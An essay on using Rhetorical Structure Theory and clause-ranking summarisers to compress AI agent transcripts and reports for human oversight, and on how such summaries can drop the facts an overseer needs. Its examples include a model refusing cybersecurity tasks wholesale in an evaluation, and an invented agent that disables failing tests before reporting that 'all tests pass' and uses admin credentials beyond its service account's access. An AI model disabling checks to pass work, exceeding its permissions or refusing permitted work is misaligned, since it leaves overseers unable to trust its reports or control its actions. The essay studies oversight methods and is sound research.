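# Rhetorical Structure Theory for compressing long model outputs for human oversight

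## Discourse structure and what an overseer reads for

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) describes how the parts of a written text work together. An analyst divides the text into clauses, decides what each clause or group of clauses does for its neighbour, and builds a tree in which some clauses are central to the writer's purpose and the rest support them. William Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen started the work in about 1983 at the University of Southern California. According to the RST site's *Intro to RST*, their team wanted to program a computer to write, and no existing theory of discourse was detailed enough to guide the programming. Mann and Thompson's *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (1988) gave the theory its standard form.

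The tree also ranks the clauses, so we can summarise a text largely by keeping the clauses near the top and dropping the others. Researchers were already building summarisers on this idea in the 1990s. It might also help overseers, the people who must approve, reject or investigate what an AI model has produced or done, because they often face more text than they can read. Ranking the clauses would give them an extractive summary, meaning one made only of units copied from the source. It is much less clear whether such a summary is a good basis for checking a model, because the tree follows the writer's purpose, which differs from the overseer's.

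### How much there is to read

Most of the text comes from agents, models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, and reading the results. An agent transcript is the full record of the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. Transluce, which builds software for analysing these records, reports that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

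In one case study, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts per model at each task, and collected 6,390 transcripts. Most contained between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran past 10,000 words. If half of them reached 10,000 words, reading that half at 250 words a minute would take more than 2,100 hours, which is over a working year.

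The staff read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used counts, keyword searches and a second model's labels to find out how common the oddities were. One model, anonymised as B4, refused in about 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of an apology for being unable to comply, which it typically entered into the tool meant for submitting answers.

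The headline figure for each model was the share of tasks it solved at least once in ten tries. This figure is also a very severe compression of the transcripts, and it did not distinguish B4's refusals from failures of skill. After the staff found the refusals, they concluded that they could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never attempted. They also criticized pass rates more generally, because two models with similar scores may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

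Most of a full transcript goes unread, but a pass rate leaves out nearly everything in it. RST offers one principled way to choose what to keep in a summary of intermediate length.

### Clauses, relations and the tree

The smallest piece of text in an RST analysis is the elementary discourse unit (EDU). Analysts may in principle choose units of any size. *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis* (Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson, 1989) uses clauses, but a clause that serves as the subject or object of another clause stays attached to it. So does a restrictive relative clause, such as "who were furious" in "officials who were furious".

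A discourse relation is the role one span of text plays in relation to another, nearly always its neighbour. In most relations, one span is the nucleus, which is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other is the satellite, which supports or qualifies it. In *RST Revisited*, Stede counts 21 such relations among the 24 in the 1988 set. The other three (Sequence, Contrast and Joint) link spans of equal standing.

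Every relation's definition lists what must be true of the nucleus, of the satellite and of the two together, then the effect the writer plausibly wanted, and then the "locus of effect", the span or spans in which that effect lies. The Evidence relation is the usual example. The table gives Mann and colleagues' definition of it next to the RST site's definition of Condition.

| Field | Evidence | Condition |
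|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | The reader may not believe it as firmly as the writer would like | No constraint |
| Satellite | The reader believes it or will find it credible | Presents a hypothetical, future or otherwise unrealised situation |
| Both together | Taking in the satellite raises the reader's belief in the nucleus | Whether the nucleus comes about depends on whether the satellite does |
| Effect | The reader believes the nucleus more | The reader recognises the dependence |
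| Locus of effect | Nucleus | Nucleus and satellite |

Mann and colleagues illustrate the Evidence relation with a letter to the computer magazine *BYTE*. The nucleus is a reader's praise for a tax program from an earlier issue: "The program as published for calendar year 1980 really works." The satellite is the next sentence, in which the reader reports entering the figures from a 1980 tax return and getting, within minutes, a result that matched the hand calculation to the penny. Other subscribers might doubt the general claim, but they have little reason to doubt the anecdote, which makes the claim easier to believe. No "because" or "for example" links the two sentences, and the definition of Evidence does not require such a connective.

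The *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* list four tasks for analysing a text: break it into EDUs, decide which neighbours to join and in what order, choose a relation for each join, and decide which side is the nucleus, which mostly follows from the relation. Two joined spans form a larger span, which can then enter another relation, and the analyst continues until one span covers the whole text. The result is the discourse tree, with the EDUs as its leaves.

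The main worked example in the 1989 report is a fund-raising letter that the lobbying organisation Zero Population Growth sent out in November 1985. The letter opens with telephones ringing all day after the group released its Urban Stress Test, a survey of population pressures in 184 American urban areas. The group describes the survey, complains that its small staff is overwhelmed, and explains what local activists could do with the results. The request comes near the end: "Please make a special contribution to Zero Population Growth today." In one more sentence, the group promises to use the money at once.

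In the tree, the request is the nucleus of the whole body of the letter. Everything before it forms one large satellite, linked by Motivation (the satellite increases the reader's desire to perform the action in the nucleus), and the closing promise forms a second, small one. Within the large satellite, the nucleus is the passage on how badly the group needs help, and the analysts label the text on either side as Evidence for that need. The full analysis uses 30 links and 14 different relations, and only eight of the relations have an explicit signal such as "but" or "even though". Readers infer the rest, so a program that only searched for connectives would miss most of the structure.

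Mann and Thompson supported the division into nuclei and satellites with a deletion test, which Stede reconstructs. Following the nucleus at every level from the root of the tree leads to a single leaf. Deleting that unit makes the text's message hard or impossible to work out. Deleting every nucleus leaves an incoherent string of remarks. Deleting the satellites instead leaves a text that reads a little roughly but still conveys what the original is about. In Stede's example, a speaker says that tomorrow's weather will be nice, mentions having heard the forecast on the radio, and concludes that the picnic can go ahead. The radio forecast is a satellite, so the speaker could omit it or replace it with other evidence without changing the main point about the picnic.

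The test works well for checking whether a message survives cutting, but not whether the message is true. A listener who doubted the claim about the weather would ask about the clause that the test marks as dispensable.

### Where a relation's effect lies

Evidence and Condition belong to two different families of relations, presentational and subject-matter. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* describes presentational relations, which include Evidence, Motivation and Justify, as intended to increase some inclination in the reader, such as belief in a claim or the desire to act. Subject-matter relations, which include Condition, Purpose and the various relations of cause and result, are intended only to make the reader recognise that the relation holds.

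The division between presentational and subject-matter relations largely matches the one by locus of effect. In a presentational relation, the effect lies in the nucleus alone, and Mann and colleagues describe the satellite as supporting the nucleus without contributing to it. In a subject-matter relation, the effect lies in both spans, and each contributes. This difference matters when deleting text. For example, an agent's report might say, "The payment will go through if the bank approves it." Removing the satellite, "if the bank approves it", leaves a different and stronger claim. Removing an Evidence satellite leaves the claim unchanged but gives the reader less reason to believe it.

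Mann and colleagues turned this into a procedure for finding the essence of a text. The analyst works from the top of the tree down to the leaves, removing each satellite whose relation has its locus in the nucleus only. This leaves one sentence from the body of the fund-raising letter, the request for a contribution. They argue that this pruning is safer than an informal summary, which may dwell on one portion of a text and misrepresent the whole.

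The result is a good account of what the letter was for. But a reader deciding whether to give would want to know whether the organisation is really short of money and what it would do with a gift. The letter has some information on both points, but all of it is inside Motivation satellites, so pruning removes it.

In a Concession relation, the writer admits something that seems to count against the nucleus but holds that both are true. Mann and colleagues list Concession among the relations whose locus is the nucleus only, but their definition a few pages later gives the locus as both spans. Stede also treats it as a problematic member of the presentational family. In another invented example, "Although two tests still fail, the release is ready", the satellite contains the fact that an overseer would most want to see. Whether pruning keeps it depends on which of Mann and colleagues' two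 entries the analyst follows.

Choosing one label per pair of spans raises a related difficulty. Moore and Pollack used a two-sentence example about a presidential veto to argue that discourse needs both an analysis of how the writer is trying to affect the reader and an analysis of how the facts connect. If a satellite gives both the cause of an event and the evidence that it will happen, labeling it "cause" protects it from pruning, but labeling it "evidence" does not.

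### The writer's purpose

RST defines the nucleus as the span more central to the writer's purpose, and for some relations only this distinguishes it from the satellite. The clearest example is Non-volitional Result, in which the nucleus presents a cause and the satellite presents its result. The RST site also requires the nucleus to be more central to the writer's purpose. In its example, about an industrial explosion in Mexico, the nucleus is the statement that the blast destroyed the plant and most of the surrounding suburbs, and the satellite is the statement that several thousand people were injured and about 300 are still in hospital.

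A hospital administrator would rank the clause about the injuries above the one about the explosion. Another journalist might do the same, and the relation would then be Non-volitional Cause, with the injuries as nucleus and the explosion as satellite. The facts would be the same in both versions, but the writer would be using them differently.

Because an analyst cannot look into the writer's mind, every judgement in an RST analysis has the form "it is plausible to the analyst that the writer intended this". This helps when the writer is a language model, because the analyst doesn't have to settle whether the model has purposes in any deep sense. A reader only has to be able to plausibly assign a reason to each clause, which is usually possible with a fluent report.

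The kind of text is a bigger worry. Mann and colleagues drew on more than 400 texts, including memos, advertisements, recipes and *Scientific American* articles, and the RST site describes the theory's base as edited or carefully prepared writing. In 1989 they acknowledged that nobody had yet effectively related RST to dialogue. They also treated a magazine or a news broadcast as a structured collection of texts rather than a single unified text. An agent transcript, with its commands, error messages and scraps of commentary, looks more like such a collection. The final report, in which an agent describes its work to its user at the end of a task, is much closer to what the theory was made for.

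### What the summary is for

In *Automatic summarising* (1998), the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones divided nearly all the summarising systems of the time into two kinds. Text extraction copies the passages that the source marks as important through position, word frequency or cue phrases. Pruning an RST tree is a refined version of this that uses nuclei as the marks. Fact extraction retrieves kinds of information that someone has chosen beforehand, whether or not the author thought them significant. This suits a reader with definite questions, but someone must specify those questions, often with a lot of effort, and the program misses anything they did not think to ask about.

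She argued more broadly that no summary is good in general, because what it should contain depends on who will read it, in what situation and for what use. A summary that merely reflects its source makes hidden assumptions about all three. She concluded that "it is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for."

Sparck Jones gave the example of public librarians who use summaries of book reviews to decide which books to buy. The summaries can be tested by whether librarians who read them make the same purchases as they would have made from the full reviews. This is better than checking whether each summary captures the review's key points, because people disagree about what those are and capturing them is not the summary's purpose. Sparck Jones warned that such a study would be laborious, since it needs independent decisions and probably a large sample. She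 also noted that if a librarian cannot reach a decision, the fault may lie in the review and not in the summary.

Both points apply to oversight with little change. A compressed transcript or report should be judged by whether overseers make the same decisions from it as they would from the full record. If a model's report omits something, even a perfect summary of that report will omit it too.

One step in Sparck Jones's argument carries over less well to agent outputs. She justified fairly shallow methods by reasoning that if content is important, the writer wanted readers to get it and so will have emphasised and repeated it. That is reasonable for a news story, but an agent may mention something important, such as a skipped check, only once and in a subordinate clause. Every method that infers importance from how the source presents its content will then underrate it.

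Oversight-relevant content consists of the facts that could change an overseer's decision, whether or not the writer made them prominent, so what counts as relevant depends on the decision. B4's refusals were highly relevant to evaluators who wanted to state what the model was capable of, but would have mattered little to someone checking only whether it had damaged the test machine. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when its staff asked what should count as an "issue" in a transcript. They considered defining it as any property that affects the capability claims one can make from the results, or as a spurious failure that would disappear with slightly more effort spent on getting the model to perform. A reader would look for different things in the same transcript depending on which definition they used.

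Information an overseer needs can appear anywhere in a discourse tree. If an agent opens its report by saying that it deleted the wrong database, the writer and the overseer share a main point, and an extractive summary built on nuclei will work well. If the report opens with the success of the migration and mentions the deletion in a concession, the same procedure may cut the clause the overseer most needs. Later researchers refined the procedure by giving each EDU an importance score, which is higher when the EDU represents a span closer to the root, but the scores still depend on how the writer arranged the text. The practical question is when the clauses central to the writer's purpose are also the ones the overseer needs.

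## Ranking the clauses of a magazine article

Linguists had suggested since the late 1980s that the nuclei of a discourse tree would make a good summary of its text. In 1997 Daniel Marcu, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, knew of no experiment that had tested this, so he designed one. He worked out how to rank a text's clauses from its tree, wrote a program that could build the tree automatically, and compared the top-ranked clauses with those that readers considered important. His short paper *From discourse structures to text summaries* gives the main results. His thesis, *The Rhetorical Parsing, Summarization, and Generation of Natural Language Texts* (1997), gives the formulas and the results for each article.

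### From tree to score

The ranking is based on promotion, which works from the leaves of the tree to the root and gives every span a small set of units that represent it. A leaf promotes itself, and every higher node promotes whatever its nuclei promote. A satellite's units therefore go no further, but when both spans are nuclei, as in Contrast, the units of both move up.

Marcu justified this by assuming that when a relation holds between two large spans of text, it also holds between their most important units. For example, one paragraph elaborates on another because its main clause elaborates on the other's main clause.

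An EDU's importance score depends on how high it rises. In a tree with *n* levels, if the highest node that promotes the EDU lies *k* steps below the root, then

score = *n* − *k*

A unit that reaches the root scores *n*. To compute the score, a program starts at the root with the value *n* and checks whether the root promotes the unit. If it doesn't, the program searches both branches with the value *n* − 1, continues downwards in the same way, and keeps the larger result. A parenthetical remark inside a clause scores one less than the clause itself. (A recent test of tree position, *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), uses a close relative of this score, the number of satellite relations between a unit and the root.)

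Marcu's formula scores every satellite below its nucleus, whatever the relation between them, so it doesn't protect Conditions as Mann and colleagues' pruning did. A short enough summary of the agent's report about a payment will therefore keep "The payment will go through" and drop "if the bank approves it". Marcu argued that summaries made of nuclei read well because a nucleus can be understood without its satellite. The payment clause can also be understood alone, but without the condition it becomes an unconditional prediction, which the agent didn't make.

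### The Mars text

The shortest article in the experiment is 161 words long and is about the weather on Mars. Marcu divided it by hand into 18 EDUs, and his program built a six-level tree for it. The program found fewer boundaries than he did, so EDUs that fall within the same program unit share a score.

In the first paragraph, unit 8 is the claim that any liquid water would evaporate almost instantly, and unit 9 is the reason, low atmospheric pressure. Unit 8 is the nucleus, so the pair promotes it. A Contrast relation then joins the pair to unit 7, which is about the midday sun in the tropics occasionally thawing ice. Both sides of the contrast are nuclei, so the larger span promotes units 7 and 8. But that span is a satellite of units 5 and 6, which are about temperatures at the equator and near the poles, so units 7 and 8 are promoted no further. They end three steps below the root,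 and each scores 6 − 3 = 3.

Units 5 and 6, in turn, belong to a satellite of the opening sentence, whose main clause is unit 4, "Mars experiences frigid weather conditions." Unit 4 therefore represents the first paragraph, and unit 12 represents the second by the same reasoning. The program treated the second paragraph as an Elaboration of the first, so only unit 4 reaches the root, and unit 12 stops one step below it.

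| Score | Units | Content | Judges out of 13 who rated each unit very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Mars is very cold | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | Most of its weather is blowing dust or carbon dioxide | 11 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 16, 18 | Typical temperatures; no melting even at the summer pole | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 | Distant orbit and thin air; occasional thaws in the tropics; a little water and some ice clouds; winter blizzards | 0 to 4 |
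| 2 | 2, 17 | Distance from the sun compared with Earth's; constant summer daylight at the pole | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | Low pressure makes the water evaporate | 1 |

The lowest score we include determines the summary's length. Keeping only the top score gives a one-clause summary, that Mars is cold. Including units that score 5 adds the dust and carbon dioxide. Including those that score 4 brings the total to six units, which read as a reasonable short account of Martian weather. Nine units tie at 3, so including them takes the summary from six units to 15 out of 18. The scores don't rank these nine, so a summary of, say, half the text needs some other way to break the tie.

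The six-unit version would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether Mars ever has liquid water. Its only statement about melting is that even at the summer pole, "temperatures never warm enough to melt frozen water". The clause about occasional thaws in the tropics ranks just too low to be included, and the clause explaining why the water doesn't last has the lowest score in the article. The ranking accurately reflects the article's focus on weather.

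### How the program chose a tree

The program built a tree by looking for connectives such as "although" and "because", based on Marcu's study of more than 450 such markers in about 7,900 text fragments. Where it found no marker, it used shared vocabulary to guess how neighbouring passages were related. These clues usually allowed several valid trees, and the program picked the one that leaned furthest to the right. It measured the lean by subtracting the depth of the left branch from the depth of the right branch at every node and adding up the differences.

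Marcu preferred right-leaning trees because people usually put the most important ideas first and then elaborate on them, as journalists learn to do. If a writer puts the main point last, a program with this preference is likely to treat it as an elaboration of something less important.

### Thirteen readers and two analysts

Marcu chose five *Scientific American* texts that he considered well written, containing 160 EDUs in total. He asked 13 graduate students in computer science to rate every EDU. A 2 meant that the unit was very important and belonged in a concise summary, a 1 that it belonged only in a longer one, and a 0 that it belonged in neither. He told the judges there were no right answers and set no limit on how many units they could choose.

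At least seven judges gave the same rating to 140 of the 160 units, whereas random ratings produced that much agreement on only about 50. A majority rated 36 units very important, 8 moderately important and 96 unimportant. Marcu used the 36 very important units as his standard.

Two computational linguists who knew RST well also drew a tree for each text. Their rankings had an overall correlation of 0.80 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), ranging from 0.96 on one text to 0.65 on the Mars article. In that article, they disagreed about a sentence that begins by conceding that the atmosphere holds a small amount of water and that ice clouds sometimes form. The first analyst's tree puts those two clauses well below the main clause about dust and carbon dioxide, while the second analyst's tree ranks all three equally. Trained analysts therefore face the same uncertainty over Concession.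 Four of the judges thought the clause about water very important, more than chose any other unit outside the top two.

From each ranking, Marcu took roughly the same share of units as the judges had marked very important in that text. Recall is the proportion of the judges' units that a method finds, and precision is the proportion of the method's units that the judges also chose. He ran the Microsoft Office 97 summariser on the same texts, along with a program that chose units at random. He then repeated the comparison for whole sentences, counting every unit in a sentence as important if any of them was.

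| Method | Clause recall | Clause precision | Sentence recall | Sentence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.7% | 25.7% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Microsoft Office 97 | 27.8% | 25.6% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| Marcu's program | 52.8% | 50.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| First analyst's trees | 55.6% | 66.7% | 69.0% | 81.6% |
| Second analyst's trees | 55.6% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 74.5% |

The trees clearly carry information about what readers find important. The commercial program, which relied mainly on word frequency, did little better than chance, while Marcu's program found about twice as many of the important clauses. The scores for sentences are all higher, partly because important sentences are easier to pick out than important clauses, as the higher score for random choice shows.

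These numbers are small, though. Each analyst's trees selected 30 clauses and found 20 of the 36 important ones, while the program selected 38 and found 19. Their recall differs by one clause, and the program's precision is lower because it selected more clauses. Results also varied a lot between texts. The program matched the judges perfectly on the Mars article, which has only 18 units. The hand-drawn trees had their lowest recall on the longest article, at 70 units, where the two analysts' trees found six and five of the 12 important clauses. Five texts are too few to establish that the method gets worse with length, but even the longest had only 725 words, far fewer than the outputs that overseers struggle with.

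Sparck Jones would also have objected that the judges rated importance "to a potential summary" without being told who would read it or why, and had no decision to make themselves. Their agreement reflects a general reader's idea of the main points, and Marcu's results show that the writer's nuclei are a fair guide to that.

### Important satellites

Even experts' trees missed 16 of the 36 clauses. Marcu noticed that his program scored closer to the analysts than the analysts did to a perfect score. He concluded that a better way of turning trees into scores might help more than a better parser.

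He examined the text on which the first analyst's tree had done worst, a 27-unit article about smart cards. Unit 3 states that the cards have two main advantages over magnetic-stripe cards. Unit 4 gives one of them, that they hold 10 or even 100 times as much information, and unit 6 gives the other, that they can carry out complex tasks with a terminal. The judges wanted all three units. The analyst had made units 4 and 6 satellites in an Elaboration relation, so they ranked below unit 3 and were left out of the summary, which mentions two advantages without naming either.

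A long passage after unit 6 gives an example of the second advantage. It is also satellite material, and the judges marked none of it as important. Satellite status is therefore a poor guide to a clause's importance in this article, since some satellites supply what the nucleus only introduces and others can be cut without loss. Marcu suggested that the score should depend on the relation, perhaps raising certain elaborations and lowering examples.

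Other mismatches involved clauses with equal standing in the tree rather than satellites. The judges sometimes wanted only the first of two such clauses. For instance, they chose the clause about how long smart cards had been in development and left out the one about their use in Europe. They also valued a clause that introduced a new topic, the standards for smart cards. Marcu thought the structure of the text alone could not explain the choice between equal clauses.

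### Choosing a tree for its summary

By 1998 Marcu had concluded that the distinction between nuclei and satellites is not enough to produce very high-quality summaries. In *Improving summarization through rhetorical parsing tuning*, published that year, he tried to bring in other signs of importance. Many summarisers at the time gave each sentence points for features such as its position, its resemblance to the title and its links to other sentences. Marcu objected to adding the tree score to these points because a subsidiary clause could then outrank the clause it depends on. His example was again the Mars sentence, where the concession about water might get more points than the main clause about dust.

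Instead, he used the other signs to choose between candidate trees. The program rated each tree on seven criteria, including the old preference for trees that lean right, whether the promoted units resembled the title, whether they came from the beginning or end of the text, and how many of the tree's relations had explicit connectives. A search procedure adjusted the weight of each criterion to make the summaries match the human ones as closely as possible.

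On the *Scientific American* texts, this raised recall for clauses from 53% to 68% and precision from 50% to 74%. The F-value, which combines the two, was 70.4%, compared with 71.3% for an average judge measured against the majority. The procedure had tuned seven weights on the same five texts that produced these scores, so they are weak evidence of near-human performance. Marcu called his figures "only suggestive" because he had too little data for a proper cross-check. At sentence level, the program remained about 12 points behind the judges.

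He also tried the method on 40 newspaper articles, from which five people had chosen sentences to make summaries of 10% and 20% of the text. The table gives its F-values alongside those of a simple method that takes only the opening sentences.

| Texts and unit of summary | Human judges | Tuned program | Opening of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 10% of sentences | 79.4% | 75.4% | 71.9% |
| News, 20% of sentences | 72.8% | 65.2% | 56.5% |
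| *Scientific American*, clauses | 71.3% | 70.4% | 39.7% |
| *Scientific American*, sentences | 78.7% | 66.7% | 54.2% |

The tree adds little to a very short summary of a news story, because the reporter has put the main points at the top. It helps more with longer summaries and with articles that develop an argument. No set of weights worked best in every case, and weights tuned for 10% summaries did worse than the others at 20%.

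In the original experiment, the tree was an independent account of the text, so its agreement with readers was a finding. In the tuned version, the program chooses a tree partly because it leads to the summary that readers wanted. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the nuclei weaker evidence of the writer's purpose. Also, once the program has chosen a tree, evidence from the title or the wording cannot raise a satellite above its nucleus.

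### Fitting a word limit

A summary usually has a word limit, and taking units from the top of a ranking until the space runs out may waste room on one long clause when two short ones would have been better. Hirao, Yoshida and colleagues (2013), in *Single-Document Summarization as a Tree Knapsack Problem*, treated the choice as an optimisation problem. A knapsack problem is to choose which items to pack in a bag with limited capacity, given their values and weights. In their version, an item can go in only if the item it depends on goes in too.

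In an RST tree, the EDUs are all leaves and the relations join spans, so the tree doesn't directly show which EDU depends on which. The researchers convert it into a dependency tree, in which every node is an EDU. Each larger span's head is the leftmost EDU in it that is directly a nucleus. An EDU that is directly a satellite becomes a child of the head of the nearest span above it that has one. For an EDU that is directly a nucleus, they find the nearest satellite span containing it and attach the EDU to the head of the span above that. If there is no such satellite span, the EDU is the root.

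Marcu's Mars tree illustrates this. "Mars experiences frigid weather conditions" is the root, at depth 1. The temperature readings attach to it at depth 2, the clause about evaporating water attaches to the readings at depth 3, and the reason for the evaporation is at depth 4. The program then solves the following problem, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if EDU *i* is in the summary and 0 otherwise.

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
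|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise Σ *x*ᵢ · W(*e*ᵢ) / Depth(*e*ᵢ) | Collect as much weight as possible, with less credit for deeper units |
| Length limit | Σ *ℓ*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ ≤ *L* | The chosen units, each *ℓ*ᵢ words long, fit within *L* words |
| Parent constraint | *x* of the parent of *i* ≥ *x*ᵢ, for every *i* with a parent | A unit can appear only if its parent does |

The weight W of a unit is the sum of its words' frequencies in the whole document. Problems of this kind can be very slow to solve, but standard solvers find the best answer quickly enough for documents of ordinary size.

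The parent constraint keeps a summary coherent, but it makes deep content use more of the word limit. In the Mars text, the reason for the evaporation takes six words. To include it, a summary must also include the clause it explains, the temperature readings and the root, which comes to 47 words. The objective also counts the reason at only a quarter of its weight. So under a tight limit, a reason or qualification deep in the tree will rarely be included unless it contains very frequent words.

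Hirao and colleagues tested the method on 30 *Wall Street Journal* articles, each with a hand-drawn tree and a human summary about a tenth as long as the article. They scored each output with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with the human summary. They ran both tree methods twice to see how much the quality of the tree matters, once with the hand-drawn trees and once with trees from an automatic parser that scored only around 0.5 for accuracy.

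| Method | F-score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tree knapsack, hand-drawn trees | 0.310 | 0.321 |
| Tree knapsack, parser's trees | 0.281 | 0.284 |
| Marcu's ranking, hand-drawn trees | 0.291 | 0.272 |
| Marcu's ranking, parser's trees | 0.236 | 0.219 |
| Maximum coverage of frequent words, no tree | 0.279 | 0.295 |
| Plain knapsack, no tree | 0.251 | 0.266 |
| Opening of the article | 0.255 | 0.240 |

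With good trees, the knapsack method came first on both measures, though its lead over maximum coverage was not statistically significant. Parsing errors also hurt it less. With the parser's trees, it still scored higher than the article's opening lines, while Marcu's ranking scored lower. The plain knapsack left out both the parent constraint and the discount for depth, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

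One of the articles is about the Fuji, a Japanese apple that might displace the Red Delicious in American shops. Maximum coverage, which doesn't use a tree, produced a summary with fragments such as "Scowls." and a clause in which a grower "says" something that the summary leaves out. The knapsack summary reads better and includes the main point about the Fuji. But it opens with "We'll still have mom and apple pie" and omits the article's next sentence, "On second thought, make that just mom," in which the writer retracts the statement.

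The parent constraint can't prevent this because it stops a child from appearing without its parent but lets a parent appear without any of its children. The objective also ignores the type of relation, so the program can't treat a retraction or a condition differently from an example. An overseer would need a second constraint that forced retractions and conditions into the summary whenever their parents appeared, and that would require reliable labels for the relations. In this article the error only spoils a joke, but the same selection rule could keep an agent's statement that a job succeeded and drop the correction that follows.

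### What later summarisers changed

Louis, Joshi and Nenkova (2010) returned to Marcu's suggestion that the type of relation should count. In *Discourse indicators for content selection in summarization*, they compared the structure of news articles with the meaning of the relations as signs of importance. Structure was the more robust sign. The meaning of the relations helped to rule content out but did not identify important content by itself. This supports basing the score on structure, at least when the aim is to find what a general reader would call the main points.

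The EDU also works well as a unit for summaries. Li, Thadani and Stent (2016), in *The Role of Discourse Units in Near-Extractive Summarization*, studied previews that *New York Times* editors had made by trimming sentences from articles. Where the editors had kept one continuous stretch of a sentence, a program starting from whole sentences would have to delete about 11.5 words on average to match the preview, while one starting from EDUs would have to delete only 1.2. In a separate set of human-written summaries, ideas shared by more of the summarisers scored higher on Marcu's scale, with the average rising from 0.64 for an idea found in one summary to 0.72 for an idea found in four or more. The difference is real but modest, and it comes from trees of the summaries themselves, so it shows how people arrange ideas they have already decided to include.

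Later systems used neural networks to select the text. The system in *Discourse-Aware Neural Extractive Text Summarization* (2019) still picks EDUs, so it can keep one clause without the rest of the sentence. Its inputs include the RST tree and a graph of which expressions refer to the same thing. Marcu had left coreference as an open problem after noticing that his summaries sometimes contained pronouns whose referents had been cut.

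Other work generates new sentences instead of copying clauses from the source. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) points out that people often write summaries that match no set of clauses in the source, and no ranking of EDUs can reproduce those. In *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025), a large language model divides a document into successively smaller chunks, from the whole text down to single sentences or parts of them, and writes one sentence for each. The new sentences can state inferences that the original only implies. For an overseer, this could solve the smart-card problem, since one sentence could both announce the advantages and name them. However, the overseer would then be reading a second model's wording instead of the source's.

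*From Context to EDUs* (2025) also keeps the original words, but selects them by their relevance to a query. The system is designed to shorten the material that a language model has to read. It builds a tree of EDUs in which every node points to its exact place in the source, and then selects the branches relevant to the query. A reader who asked whether Mars has liquid water could in principle get the clauses about the tropical thaw, however low they were in the tree. The tree still helps to keep related clauses together. Like the fact extraction that Sparck Jones described, this method requires someone to think of the question first.

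## Ranking the clauses of a model's report

The articles in these experiments were written to inform general readers, but an agent's final report goes to someone who may have to approve the work. To see how the ranking treats such a report, suppose that an agent has moved a company's billing system to a new database and sends its user the report below, in which the EDUs are numbered.

> (1) The migration is complete, (2) and all tests pass (3) now that I have disabled two that were failing. (4) I moved the billing records (5) using the admin credentials (6) because the service account lacked write access. (7) The dashboard loads in 0.8 seconds, (8) which is half the previous time. (9) If the nightly job runs before the cache is rebuilt, (10) some invoices will be sent twice.

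The agent has hidden nothing here. It reports that it disabled tests, states whose credentials it used and warns of a problem that could reach customers.

Unit 1 is the main claim. Units 2 and 3 support it as Evidence, and unit 3 is a Circumstance of unit 2, meaning that it sets the framework for interpreting unit 2. The other three sentences have equal standing and together form an Elaboration of the first sentence. Units 5 and 6 give the Means (the method) of the move in unit 4, and unit 6 is the Cause of unit 5. Unit 8 elaborates on unit 7, and unit 9 is the Condition of unit 10.

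The tree has five levels, so under Marcu's rule a unit that reaches the root scores 5. Every other unit scores one point less for each level it stops below the root.

| Score | Units | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | The migration is complete |
| 4 | 4, 7, 10 | I moved the billing records; the dashboard loads in 0.8 seconds; some invoices will be sent twice |
| 3 | 2 | All tests pass |
| 2 | 3, 5, 8, 9 | After I disabled two that were failing; using the admin credentials; half the previous time; if the nightly job runs before the cache is rebuilt |
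| 1 | 6 | Because the service account lacked write access |

A summary of the top four units reads: "The migration is complete. I moved the billing records. The dashboard loads in 0.8 seconds. Some invoices will be sent twice." It is fluent and, at 21 words, well under half the length of the original. But six of those words describe a loading time that is unlikely to affect anyone's approval, and the summary leaves out the disabled tests and the admin credentials. It also turns a conditional warning into a flat prediction. An overseer who read only the summary would think the duplicate invoices were certain and might cancel the migration, whereas one who read the full report could prevent them by rebuilding the cache before the nightly job.

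Adding the next unit, "all tests pass", makes the summary more misleading. The four-unit version doesn't mention tests, so a careful overseer might still ask about them, but the five-unit version seems to answer that question. The added unit still works as Evidence that the migration is complete, although the summary has dropped the clause that undermines it. The next step down the ranking adds four units at once, bringing the summary to 49 of the report's 56 words. The scores alone therefore produce no summary between the misleading 24-word version and almost the whole report.

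The parent constraint that Hirao and colleagues added doesn't solve this. It keeps "after I disabled two that were failing" out of any summary that lacks "all tests pass", which is sensible because readers wouldn't know what "two" referred to. But it still allows a summary to include the test results without mentioning the disabled tests, the billing records without the credentials, or the duplicate invoices without the nightly job.

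Different wording would have given the disabled tests a different rank. If the agent had written "all tests pass, but I disabled two that were failing", an analyst could call the relation a Contrast with two nuclei, and unit 3 would score 3, level with unit 2. The same fact would score 4 as a separate topic alongside the dashboard and 5 as the report's opening claim. The *RSTDT tagging ref manual* (2001), which gives the rules for annotating the 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles in the RST Discourse Treebank, has an example of how small the change in wording can be. If a reporter writes that a company's earnings were fine and then "Nevertheless" its stock fell, both clauses are nuclei, but if the first clause is "Although the earnings were fine", it becomes a satellite.

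The model under oversight writes the report, so its wording determines which facts are prominent. People, and models trained on their writing, tend to put the good news in the main clause when they report finished work, so this emphasis need not be an attempt to hide anything.

### What the satellites hold

How much an overseer loses when a satellite is cut depends partly on the relation. Cutting a Condition changes the claim itself, as with the payment that needed the bank's approval, making a promise too optimistic or a warning too alarming. A reader might sometimes guess from the verb that a condition is missing, as with "would" in the manual's example of a brewing company that "would make a takeover offer" for another firm "if it exercises the option". The verb in "Some invoices will be sent twice" gives no such hint.

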